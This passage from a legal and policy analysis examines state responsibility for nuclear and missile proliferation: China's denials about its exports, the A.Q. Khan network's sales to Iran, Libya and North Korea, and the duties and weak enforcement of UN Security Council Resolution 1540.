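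The claim that senior leaders did not know of the sale is much weaker in international law, where an official's rank makes no difference, than it was under the bank's charter. If Deutch was right that officials "at some level" approved the sale, the approval was China's act even if the cabinet had not heard of it. The sale would also be China's act if the seller was in practice a department of its ministry, as the reporter's question to Davis implied. Christopher's decision concerned wilful aid under an American statute. It did not clear China of responsibility under international law, and the State Department did not claim that it had.

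Nor did China adopt the sale afterwards. It refused to admit that the sale had taken place, which made it hard to announce any punishment of the company, because doing so would have confirmed the sale.

If officials approved the magnet sale, China had to justify it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had joined in March 1992 as one of the recognised nuclear powers. Those powers promise not to help other states build nuclear weapons. China replied that magnets were not on the trigger list, which addresses the treaty's narrower promise about specially designed equipment but not this general one. If nobody in government approved the sale, there was very little basis for accusing China of breaching the treaty.

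In the M-11 case, by contrast, the evidence of state control is strong but the legal obligation is doubtful. Einhorn attributed China's support for Pakistan's missile programme to "conscious governmental decisions", and it is hard to imagine a government exporting missiles without central approval. In July 2000 Chinese officials reportedly warned that missile proliferation would continue if the United States supplied Taiwan with missile defences, a threat that only makes sense if Beijing controlled the supply. However, the MTCR guidelines are not a treaty, and China did not belong to the regime. China had promised Washington to observe the guidelines, but it is doubtful whether it meant that promise to be legally binding.

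China had not joined the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Australia Group, a similar arrangement for chemical and biological goods, and had no part in drafting their control lists. Much of what Washington objected to broke no rule that China had accepted. Einhorn conceded that Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran was under international inspection and consistent with Beijing's obligations. Chinese officials also asked why they should restrain their sales while the United States sold large amounts of arms to Taiwan, which one of them called "also a kind of proliferation".

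### Whether the defence produced export controls

A government that says it did not know what its companies were exporting admits that its controls do not work, and American negotiators used this admission to press China for better controls. Davis said in Beijing that the next step was a proper system of licences, regulations and legislation, and China built most of that system over six years.

| Date | Chinese measure | What else was happening |
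|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | Chemical export controls, with a supplement in March 1997 | China was preparing to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| September 1997 | Nuclear export controls, allowing exports only to inspected facilities | Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October |
| June 1998 | Controls on dual-use nuclear goods | Bill Clinton visited Beijing later that month |
| August 2002 | Missile export controls and a control list | A senior American official arrived to prepare a summit |
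| October 2002 | Controls on dual-use biological goods | Jiang met George W. Bush in Texas 11 days later |

The dates suggest that summits did more than scandals to produce the rules. Chemicals were the exception, because China had a treaty to implement. The defence probably did speed up the rules on nuclear exports. Washington accepted the excuse in May 1996 on the understanding that Beijing would close the regulatory gap behind it, and China issued regulations 16 months later. In October 1997 China also joined the Zangger Committee, which maintains the trigger list. China benefited in January 1998, when Clinton certified that the 1985 nuclear agreement could take effect.

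China was slow to turn its missile promises into law. It gave Washington assurances in 1991 and 1992, in 1994 and in 2000, and each time the United States lifted or waived sanctions before China had published a law to enforce the promise. In February 2002 Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, was still telling Beijing to stop exempting contracts that predated the November 2000 pledge. China published the regulations that August, almost eight years after the 1994 joint statement that Qian signed. The rogue-company defence only partly explains the delay, since the transfers looked more like policy than accident.

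Later behaviour is consistent with this difference but does not prove it. Lincy (2021) told a congressional commission that Chinese state-owned firms no longer supply nuclear material, or equipment for producing it, to countries that do not accept inspections. Missile and chemical suppliers remained a problem well after 2002, and they came to include private traders such as Li Fangwei as well as state companies. CIA director George Tenet had told senators in March 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes operated on their own and that the government condoned their actions in other cases. Outsiders could rarely tell which cases the government had condoned, and Beijing had little reason to help them find out.

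## The A.Q. Khan network and Pakistan's denial

The Pakistani laboratory that bought China's ring magnets was exporting centrifuges by the mid-1990s. In 1994 or 1995 its director, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, asked a Dubai businessman named Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir to forward two containers of used machines from Pakistan to Iran. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir said the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which they brought in two briefcases. Khan also sold to North Korea and Libya. When the trade became public in 2004, Pakistan's government applied a version of the rogue-company defence to a state official, saying that Khan had acted alone and the state had known nothing.

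### How a buying network began to sell

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, which makes centrifuges for reactor fuel. *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* (Jaishankar, 2021) recounts that he offered his services to Pakistan after India's 1974 nuclear test and moved there in late 1975 with stolen plans. Pakistan could not make most of the centrifuge parts or buy them openly, so Khan used middlemen to buy steel tubes from the Netherlands and vacuum valves from Switzerland. Tahir met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory.

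The export business grew out of part of this purchasing operation, according to a 2005 thesis by Christopher Clary that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised. Khan already had the brokers and the shipping route through Dubai. He also had surplus stock, because Pakistan was replacing some of its first centrifuges, which had aluminium rotors, with a faster model that had steel rotors.

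Iran received centrifuge drawings in 1987 and parts for 500 of the older machines in the mid-1990s. Khan offered help to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample. They later told UN inspectors that they had received nothing. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to the British think tank RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

Libya was the network's most ambitious customer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, reconstructed the dealings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libyan officials thought the project too demanding. They bought some designs and components in 1991 and felt they had overpaid. In 1997 they received 20 complete centrifuges of an older model and parts for 200 more. Libya received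 two centrifuges of a newer model in 2000, then ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000. The network also delivered about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

Libya gave the IAEA details of what it paid the network, but the public figures vary. George Tenet, the former CIA director, recalled that the CIA put the price at $100 million and that the Libyans, when confronted, said they had thought it was $200 million.

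Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges required about a million parts, far more than Khan could take from Pakistan's stores. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how he spread the work among private workshops. Turkish firms assembled motors and power supplies. Tradefin Engineering, in South Africa, built the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and draws it out, and tried but failed to make the steel rotors. The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco supplied parts, machine tools and advice. Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, allegedly tried to buy pipes in South Africa. The workshops falsely declared the final user when they sent their goods to Dubai, where the network repackaged them for Libya.

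Many suppliers did not know what they were making. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, figured it out but continued. He told the journalist Steve Coll that he was three years from retirement and could have lost his job and part of his pension if he had reported the work (quoted in Perkovich 2006, *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*).

### One order, from Malaysia to Italy

In 2001 Tahir offered a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian firm with a factory of about 30 workers outside Kuala Lumpur. He said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner joined the factory as a technical consultant in April 2002. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and machined them into 14 types of component. Tinner took back the drawings after each job, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He left in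 October 2003 with his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

The factory sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE made 15 percent of the components destined for Libya. If Tenet's figure for the total price is right, the factory received less than 4 percent of it, although that price also covered the uranium, the designs and everything else.

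Tahir loaded the goods in Dubai onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Tripoli. American intelligence had informants inside the network by then. On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, packed with 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings, among other parts. The matching numbers suggest the parts were meant for 2,208 machines.

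The searchers missed the Turkish centrifuge parts on the same ship, which went on to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, and it later handed over the parts.

Each government on the route could see only an ordinary transaction. Singapore sold aluminium, Malaysia exported machined parts, and Dubai handled boxes in transit. Without intelligence linking the three transactions, customs officers had little reason to open a crate. Dubai's authorities had the weakest excuse, because Khan's suppliers had used the port since the late 1970s.

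### Pakistan's account and the evidence against it

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, recalled telephoning Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, in early 2004 to say that the United States would soon go public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February, saying he had acted independently of the government. Musharraf gave him a conditional pardon but kept him under house arrest. A senior general said that military commanders had known nothing of the dealings with North Korea until 2000. Khan later retracted his confession.

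Khan ran a state laboratory that the army guarded, so it is hard to see how centrifuges could have left it without officials noticing. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) cites reports that the army brigadier in charge of the laboratory's security helped ship machines to Iran. Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium hexafluoride and centrifuges were also flown from Pakistan to Libya. The IAEA could not confirm where the uranium came from, and RUSI says North Korea supplied nuclear material to Libya through the network.

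Khan said that Pakistan had sent China 135 planeloads of equipment in C-130 military transports to help it build an enrichment plant in the 1980s. If that is true, the state was exporting centrifuge technology as policy before Khan's best-known private sales, but this does not show that it approved of those sales.

The evidence of official approval is strongest for North Korea. Pakistan's Ghauri missile derives from the North Korean Nodong, and former prime minister Benazir Bhutto admitted bringing missile blueprints home from Pyongyang in 1993. Critics believe that Pakistan traded centrifuge technology for missiles. Musharraf said in 2005 that Khan had given North Korea centrifuges, but that Pakistan had paid for everything it bought and bartered nothing. The Washington Post reported that Khan told investigators that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs had known and approved of his North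 Korean dealings. Khan's word alone proves little either way, because he had good reason to spread the blame and told the public something different within days.

Musharraf also said that A.Q. Khan knew only about enrichment and nothing about bombs or missiles, which raised the question of who had given Libya a weapon design. The documents found in Libya included English notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, with remarks mocking Munir Khan, who ran Pakistan's rival nuclear agency. Albright and Hinderstein infer that the notetakers worked for A.Q. Khan. The design therefore probably came from A.Q. Khan's own organisation, which would mean Musharraf had underestimated what he had. The papers do not implicate a second agency.

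Mishra and Jaishankar wrote for Indian readers and had little sympathy for Pakistan. Bhutto, a political opponent of Musharraf, also said she did not believe Khan had acted on his own. Their suspicions are reasonable, but no published order or payment shows that the government directed a sale to Iran or Libya.

### Khan's sales under the attribution rules

The laboratory was almost certainly a state organ, so under Article 7 whatever Khan did in his official capacity was Pakistan's act, even if he did it for money, as in the *Caire* case. Attribution therefore depends on whether Khan acted as director of the laboratory or as a private trader, which differs from one shipment to another.

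The used centrifuges are the clearest case. They were state property from a guarded state plant, and Khan could send them abroad only because he ran the plant. If Tahir's account is accurate, the shipments to Iran were acts of Pakistan even if no general knew about them. The same is true of any complete machines that Libya received from Pakistan's stores.

Pakistan's link to the parts on the *BBC China* was much weaker. SCOPE, a private Malaysian factory, made them for a private broker, and there is no sign that they passed through Pakistan. Khan had lost his post as head of the laboratory in March 2001, before SCOPE started work. He remained a government adviser until 2004, but that post did not help SCOPE make the parts. Pakistan's main contribution to the cargo was a design, which Khan had largely stolen from Urenco.

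Libya received the weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002, after Khan had left the laboratory. If he handed over copies he had kept at home, Pakistan could say he acted privately. If he or his former staff took copies from the laboratory's files, the case resembles that of the centrifuges. Outsiders could not determine which happened because Pakistan let the IAEA send Khan written questions but not interview him.

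The other grounds for attribution add less. If army chiefs approved the North Korean transfers, those were acts of the state even without Article 7. Control under Article 8 matters only if Khan was a private trader at the time, and nobody has shown that the government directed his private business. Pakistan did not adopt the sales under Article 11, because it condemned them, and pardoning Khan did not make them acts of the state.

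Pakistan's failure to stop Khan is easier to establish after 2000, when American intelligence reportedly warned Musharraf's government about him. The government removed him from the laboratory in 2001, which was a reasonable first step, but the transfers to Libya continued for more than two years, and Khan reportedly visited North Korea as late as June 2002. Earlier governments had denied that he was involved and blocked inquiries, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

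### Why attribution was not enough

An accuser who proved all of this would still have had to identify an obligation that Pakistan had broken. Pakistan was in a strong position because it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran and Libya had joined, and Libya broke its inspection agreement by hiding its imports. But Pakistan was not responsible under Article 16 for helping them, because it had not itself promised to abstain from nuclear weapons or to put all its nuclear work under inspection.

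The strongest case that Pakistan breached an international limit rests on the UN arms embargo on Libya, which the Security Council imposed in 1992 and suspended in 1999. It required every state to stop its nationals from supplying Libya with arms and related material. An accuser could argue that the embargo covered the centrifuges that the Khan network supplied in 1997, because their only plausible purpose in Libya was to make a bomb. Pakistan could answer that a centrifuge is industrial equipment, not a weapon. No state appears to have made the case against Pakistan.

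The main shipments ended just before the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution requires all states to control such suppliers, whether or not they have joined the treaties.

### What followed for Pakistan and for the suppliers

In June 2004, four months after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that eases access to American military equipment. The United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Pakistan declared the Khan affair closed in May 2006. When the IAEA published its history of the Libyan programme in 2008, the foreign ministry dismissed it as "old stuff" (Dawn's *Old stuff, says FO* (2008)).

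The United States sanctioned 13 people and three private firms in January 2009, almost five years after Khan's confession. The State Department's notice, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), named three Pakistanis, including Khan. The firms were Turkish and South African. The sanctions barred all 16 from American government contracts, banned imports of their goods, and froze the assets of ten.

The State Department's *Pre-Notification of Sanctions* (2009), a leaked cable, instructed diplomats in Islamabad to reassure the Pakistani government beforehand. They were to say Washington had concluded that the government "was not involved" in giving Libya the weapon design, but that Pakistan could face much heavier penalties if evidence of involvement emerged. The warning reflected a US law that let the president waive earlier nuclear sanctions on Pakistan but ended the waiver if Pakistan transferred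 a weapon design that it knew the recipient meant to use. A finding against the state would have brought back the sanctions of the 1990s against an ally during the war in Afghanistan.

The cable also contained prepared answers for reporters. Asked why it had sanctioned no country, the department would reply that the laws it was using did not target countries. That was true of the provisions it had chosen, but the Export-Import Bank's charter also contained the ban on countries that wilfully help others get the bomb, which Christopher had considered applying over the magnets. Asked about Pakistan's involvement, the department would say that the government had denied any and that "we have no information to refute this". It would add that it did not need direct access to Khan, but investigators who had never questioned him, the main witness, were poorly placed to refute the denial.

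The same cable praised Pakistan for continuing to restrict Khan's movements. A few weeks later, a Pakistani court ended his house arrest. He died in 2021 without standing trial.

Khan's foreign partners faced a greater legal risk than he did. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, said that those convicted with Swiss help in Germany and South Africa had all received lengthy prison sentences, although the South African sentences were suspended.

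| Country | Accused | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 50 months |
| Switzerland | Marco Tinner | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 41 months |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 24 months, suspended |
| Switzerland | The Tinners' assistant | Breaking the war material law | Acquitted |
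| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Aiding Libya's programme | Prison |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Aiding Libya's programme | Long prison terms, suspended |
| Malaysia | Tahir | None made public | Detention |
| Pakistan | Khan and laboratory staff | None | Pardon for Khan, and no prosecutions |

AFP's *Switzerland sentences three in Libyan nuclear case* (2012) reports the Swiss sentences. Both brothers had already spent about the length of their sentences in pre-trial detention and left the court free. In 2019 the United States lifted its sanctions on Tahir, the network's chief organiser (State Department, *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions*, 2019).

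### The Tinner files

None of the Tinners was on the American list, possibly because they had reportedly been working for the CIA. The Swiss government went to unusual lengths to keep that part of their story out of court.

Swiss prosecutors opened a case in October 2004, after the IAEA gave the government a list of suspects. They seized computers and papers that included plans for nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2007 the cabinet refused to let them prosecute the family for any work for a foreign intelligence service. That year the justice minister, Christoph Blocher, discussed the case in Washington and, by his own account, turned down an American request for the files (Dawn). On 14 November 2007 the cabinet ordered the destruction of everything the investigators had seized from the family.

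The cabinet justified destroying the plans on the grounds that they could reach terrorists and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep them (Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*). The danger was real, but the cabinet's reading of the treaty is strained. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them or seek help in making them, and keeping police evidence in a safe does neither. Switzerland also had an obvious alternative, since the IAEA was already storing Libya's weapon documents under seal outside Libya. The danger also does not explain why the order covered all the seized material. A parliamentary panel found in 2009 that there had been no immediate threat to Switzerland's security.

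Swiss commentators suspected the CIA had asked for the destruction to protect its informants (Hirter). Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, the justice minister at the time of the disclosure, said the investigation files themselves had survived. The examining magistrate recovered copies of some papers, but every seized computer disk was gone. Khan said the lost papers would have helped prove his innocence.

The dispute resumed at the end of 2008, when prosecutors found more copies in their archives. In July 2009 the cabinet announced that it would destroy the weapon documents among them. Police acting for a judge then raided a federal police office and seized a safe containing the key to the papers. The cabinet replied that the judge's order had "no effect" (DW). After the trial the government destroyed the copies, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy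 copies of Tinner files*.

In 2012 the court accepted a plea bargain that treated the family's cooperation with the CIA as a reason for leniency (ABC News' *Court Finds 3 Swiss Guilty of Aiding Nuclear Ring* (2012)). The cabinet had forbidden prosecutors to investigate that cooperation.

The destruction of the files would support a claim that Switzerland failed to pursue the suppliers on its territory, though the convictions would count in Switzerland's favour. The destruction also removed evidence that might have embarrassed the United States. If the CIA instructed the Tinners to make particular deliveries, those deliveries were acts of the United States under Article 8, but without the files it is much harder to find out whether the CIA gave such instructions.

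### Malaysia's missing law

The investigation in Malaysia began in November 2003, after British and American intelligence officers briefed the police. Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi's son controlled SCOPE's parent company, which made the investigation politically delicate (Dawn). The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had believed they were making oil and gas parts. Experts at Malaysia's nuclear agencies said they could not confirm from photographs that the seized components were centrifuge parts.

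The State Department apparently disagreed about what at least one manager knew. Its 2009 list included two Malaysians, one of them Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, who headed the Scomi group. The department found that both had contributed "materially and with requisite knowledge" to a nuclear programme, but it did not publish the evidence.

The police said SCOPE had broken no domestic law because Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts. They also said Malaysia had broken no international rule, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not control centrifuge equipment. They were wrong about the treaty, since Article III(2) covers specially designed enrichment equipment, and the Zangger Committee's list includes molecular pumps and housings made for centrifuges.

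Malaysia had a better argument based on the disputed word "provide", because no official had licensed the export. A country with an export law would have had to refuse the licence or explain why it granted one, so Malaysia was legally safer without such a law under the treaty as it stood.

The police also pointed out, fairly, that most of the middlemen came from Europe, where governments had agreed to stricter rules. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet workshops in both countries made centrifuge equipment for Libya. Their membership even helped the network, because other members exported to them with few checks on how the goods would be used. Malaysia passed a general export control law in 2010, seven years after the *BBC China* reached Taranto.

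## Security Council Resolution 1540 and its duties

On 28 April 2004, nearly seven months after American officials took the centrifuge parts off the *BBC China*, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which required every country to control private suppliers of this kind. Until then a government's duties depended mostly on which treaties it had joined, and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution also bound countries outside those treaties, because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it power to respond to threats to international peace, and all UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

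Resolution 1373 had similarly ordered all states to act against terrorism in 2001, after the 11 September attacks. Datan, in *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), notes that the earlier resolution drew on a recently negotiated treaty about terrorist financing. Resolution 1540 had no such treaty to draw on.

President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. The Council's five permanent members began drafting it that October and formally kept the talks among themselves until March. Early drafts called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments, as a group of countries was already doing under the American-led Proliferation Security Initiative. China agreed to the text only after that word was removed. The resolution therefore sets duties for governments within their own jurisdiction and gives nobody new authority to stop a foreign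 ship.

### The three binding paragraphs

The wording of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) separates orders from requests. In the first three paragraphs the Council "decides" that all states "shall" do certain things, while in most of the rest it only "calls upon" them to act.

Paragraph 1 forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. This limits what officials themselves may do, so a state would be in breach if its intelligence service paid a smuggler who was trying to obtain such a weapon, even if the smuggler failed. The paragraph does not specify whether the officials must have known what the smuggler was attempting, and a government that paid him unknowingly would surely argue that knowledge is required.

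Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. The laws must also prohibit attempting these activities, taking part as an accomplice, and assisting or financing them. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" gives terrorism priority but does not exempt a trafficker who sells for profit. The duty is close to Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it also covers nuclear and biological weapons and binds countries outside the treaties. Unlike Article VII, paragraph 2 does not specify criminal penalties or state whether the law must apply to a country's citizens abroad.

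Paragraph 3 is the one that affects ordinary industry. States must set up domestic controls to prevent the spread of the weapons, including controls over "related materials", and to this end must:

- account for these items and keep them secure in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- run border controls and policing that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
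- control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, as well as the financing and transport behind them, check the end user, and penalise violations.

Each government on the route of the *BBC China* cargo would have fallen short of some duty on this list. Dubai would have needed controls on goods that only passed through its port, and Malaysia an export law that covered centrifuge parts. The Council set no deadline for such laws, so Malaysia could claim a reasonable time to draft one, but the six years it took are hard to defend.

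Paragraph 3 requires states to establish and enforce effective controls, so a state does not breach it merely because a smuggler gets through. An accuser has to show that the controls were missing or poor. This is a duty of due diligence with a list of required controls, which makes it much easier to argue about than a bare duty of reasonable effort.

The checklist depends on the definition of "related materials", which is uncertain. A footnote defines them as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons and that are covered by relevant treaties, "arrangements" or national control lists. Masters credits this wording to a 2006 committee report and doubts the committee's authority to define terms, but the Council had already put the same words in the resolution. The footnote does not name the arrangements. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, objected that lists written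 by closed groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not bind outsiders. South Africa warned of conflicting lists, and of rules that might cover hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Paragraph 6 only encourages states to develop lists, so a government must control sensitive exports but is not strictly obliged to list them.

South Africa's ambassador also said of front companies that nobody applies for a licence to export to a terrorist group, so an honest licensing office needs information about the real end user, which usually comes from foreign intelligence. The *BBC China* case supports his point, since information from American informants inside the network led to the seizure. The resolution encourages cooperation against trafficking but does not require governments to share intelligence.

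### Who counts as a non-state actor

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", regardless of ownership. A state company that exports without government authorization is a non-state actor, while a private firm that builds missiles under a government contract is not. The definition therefore does not cover the permanent members' own weapons contractors.

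A licensed exporter's position is less clear. Suppose that state A licenses the firm to sell its centrifuge rotors to the government of B, which wants a bomb. The firm is acting with A's permission, so it is probably not a non-state actor, in which case paragraph 2 does not require A to prohibit the sale. But the licence does not make the sale an act of A either, so an accuser can challenge only A's decision to grant the licence.

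Whether that licence breaches the resolution depends on paragraph 3, where the duty to control exports does not mention non-state actors. Governments disagreed about the scope of this duty in the UN Security Council's open debate on the draft (*4950th meeting*, 2004). Spain, a co-sponsor, argued against limiting "proliferation" to non-state actors, because states can also spread the weapons. Pakistan recalled the sponsors' assurances that the resolution was only about non-state actors, and South Africa complained that the draft ignored proliferation by states. The text favours Spain's reading, because an export office that knowingly approves rotors for a foreign bomb is not running an effective control against proliferation. A government accused of this would still cite the sponsors' assurances in its defence.

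If A refuses the licence and the firm smuggles the rotors out, the firm could use the words "any State" to claim that it was acting under the authority of B, which had ordered the goods. If that argument worked, paragraph 2 would not cover any smuggler who sold to a government, including the people who supplied Libya. A better reading is that B cannot lawfully authorise anyone to break A's laws on A's territory. The word "lawful" also weakens the firm's claim where B has promised by treaty not to build the weapon, but the footnote does not specify whether lawfulness depends on national or international law.

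According to Masters, the resolution's treatment of manufacturers is weak because its drafters were responding to terrorism and thought of non-state actors mainly as buyers.

Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor makes the rogue-company defence harder to use. A government that says a firm acted without its authority is treating the firm as a non-state actor, so it must show that it had a law against the sale and enforced it. If it admits that officials authorised the sale, it must justify the approval under paragraph 3.

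### Pakistan's earlier transfers

Datan thought it unclear whether the resolution's definition of a non-state actor could have covered the Khan network, because lines of authority within the Pakistani state had been blurred to make denial plausible. If Khan acted alone, as Pakistan claimed, he was a non-state actor even while he ran a state laboratory. His official acts could still count as Pakistan's under the separate rule on officials who exceed their authority.

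However, the known shipments did not put Pakistan in breach of the resolution, because they ended before it became binding. The preamble refers to an effective response "henceforth". The American representative, James Cunningham, told the open debate that the draft set a standard for the future "rather than judging past actions", and the Philippines listed non-retroactivity among the draft's merits.

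From April 2004 Pakistan had to secure what remained in its laboratories and act against any of Khan's associates who went on selling. It is doubtful that it also had to prosecute Khan, since the resolution does not mention earlier offences. Outsiders could not easily check what Pakistan was doing. On the day of the vote, Akram said his government would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, much less inspections, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004).

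India had asked for a firmer rule in the debate. Its ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, said that states "cannot be absolved of accountability" on the grounds that private enterprise was behind the proliferation, but the Council did not add such a sentence to the resolution.

### Reports without penalties

The Council set up a committee of all its members to monitor how governments carried out the resolution, at first for no more than two years. It asked every state to report to the committee within six months. By the spring of 2005, 112 states had reported, many of them late. In 2022 the Council voted 15 to 0 to extend the committee for another ten years, the South China Morning Post reported in *UN votes to press countries to stop terrorists getting nukes, other WMDs*.

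The committee's experts record each country's measures in a matrix, a standard table that lists them against the resolution's requirements. A blank cell may mean that the country has no law on that requirement or that nobody has reported one. The committee uses the tables to plan assistance, not to grade countries.

Governments that find gaps can ask for help. In August 2025 the committee's chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, counted 33 requests from 24 states (the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025)). By November, he told the Council, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering assistance (the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025)). Almost twice as many states offer help as have asked for it, perhaps because asking means admitting a gap.

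No penalty follows if a government does nothing. Failing to pass the required laws is a breach, though failing to report may not be, because the Council only called for reports. Britain's representative told the 2004 debate that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision", which any permanent member can veto. The sponsors offered this assurance because other governments feared that a Chapter VII resolution might be used as a pretext for force. A year earlier the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq, relying on a disputed reading of previous resolutions.

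The general rules of state responsibility still apply, so another state could demand that a country without export controls meet its obligation under the Charter. No government appears to have made a formal claim of this kind.

### What the figures measure

By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report, and 39 had written voluntary action plans. By March 2026, 157 had named an official as a point of contact. These figures show only that governments respond to requests. In 2014, the UN's deputy secretary-general said that states had reported more than 30,000 measures to carry out the resolution (Ynet). That total is weak evidence of whether the measures work, since a country with many minor regulations would look better than one with a single good statute.

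In Southeast Asia, six of ASEAN's 11 members had enacted an export control law by 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). That is 22 years after the Council made export controls compulsory, and at least one of the six laws, Singapore's, predates the resolution, having taken effect in January 2003. The five members without such a law may control particular goods through customs or chemicals legislation in some cases, but the gaps matter because the region handles a great deal of transit trade and supplied both the aluminium and the factory for Libya's centrifuge parts.

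The committee's own comprehensive review of 2022 identified significant progress, the chair said in his November briefing, while full implementation "remains a long-term task".

The resolution places no duties directly on companies, though the Council asked governments to inform industry about the resulting laws. In March 2026 the committee's experts met the delivery company DHL, which checks shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Such checks catch parties already on the lists, so they would probably have missed the boxes from the Malaysian factory in 2003, when Washington had not yet sanctioned the factory's owners or the broker.

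### The Council as legislator

The day before the vote, Nambiar complained in his *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not envisage. He wrote that India would not accept outside rules on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty. He had asked in the open debate who would "monitor the monitors".

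Pakistan argued that a body of 15 states did not represent the world, and that five nuclear powers with vetoes were unsuited to overseeing nuclear disarmament. It added that the threat of private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction was real but not imminent, so the Council could not use Chapter VII. Brazil asked the drafters to respect the independence of national congresses, and pointed out that Article 25 made Council decisions binding even if they did not mention Chapter VII. Algeria agreed that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate but accepted the resolution as an exception, because the danger was urgent and no treaty covered it.

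The sponsors' best argument was speed. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiations could take years. They often did. Governments negotiated a convention on nuclear terrorism for seven years before they agreed on the text in April 2005. A treaty would also not have bound the countries that mattered most if they declined to sign. New Zealand had reservations about how the permanent members had drafted the resolution and called it a stopgap, but valued it for restraining states that had deliberately stayed outside the main treaties. France answered the charge that the Council was legislating by saying that the Council set the goals and left each state to choose its own penalties and regulations.

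France's answer is only half convincing, because a body that tells 191 countries to pass laws on a given subject is legislating, even if it leaves them the details. Pakistan's point about imminence is also weak, since Article 39 of the Charter refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to be imminent. The complaint about fairness is stronger. The permanent members wrote most of a text that does not limit their own arsenals, and each can veto action against itself or a friendly state.

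Still, Pakistan and Algeria voted for the resolution, and Nambiar wrote in his letter that India generally supported it. His reservations could not release India from a binding decision, and India has since acted as though it accepts the duties. In February 2026, India and the UN's disarmament office ran a course on the resolution and trade controls for more than 20 officials from nine Asian and African countries.

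### Deadlock in 2025 and the next review

The committee works by consensus, so one member can hold it up. In August 2025 it still had no programme of work for that year, and posts in its group of experts were vacant. The United States accused China of blocking the programme by promoting a "false narrative" about how export controls affect trade. China rejected the accusation. The United States also accused Russia of keeping the experts away from events on subjects such as synthetic pathogens, and from a forum on how countries implement the Biological Weapons Convention.

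Russia replied that the committee must not take on "control and oversight" or become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs. The resolution gives this position some support, since the Council asked the committee to report on implementation and gave it no power to inspect, but an expert attending a conference is not carrying out an inspection.

The committee did finish one useful document that year, its first voluntary technical guide, which it approved in about September. The guide gives governments detailed advice on the export controls in paragraph 3(d), which the Council imposed 21 years earlier.

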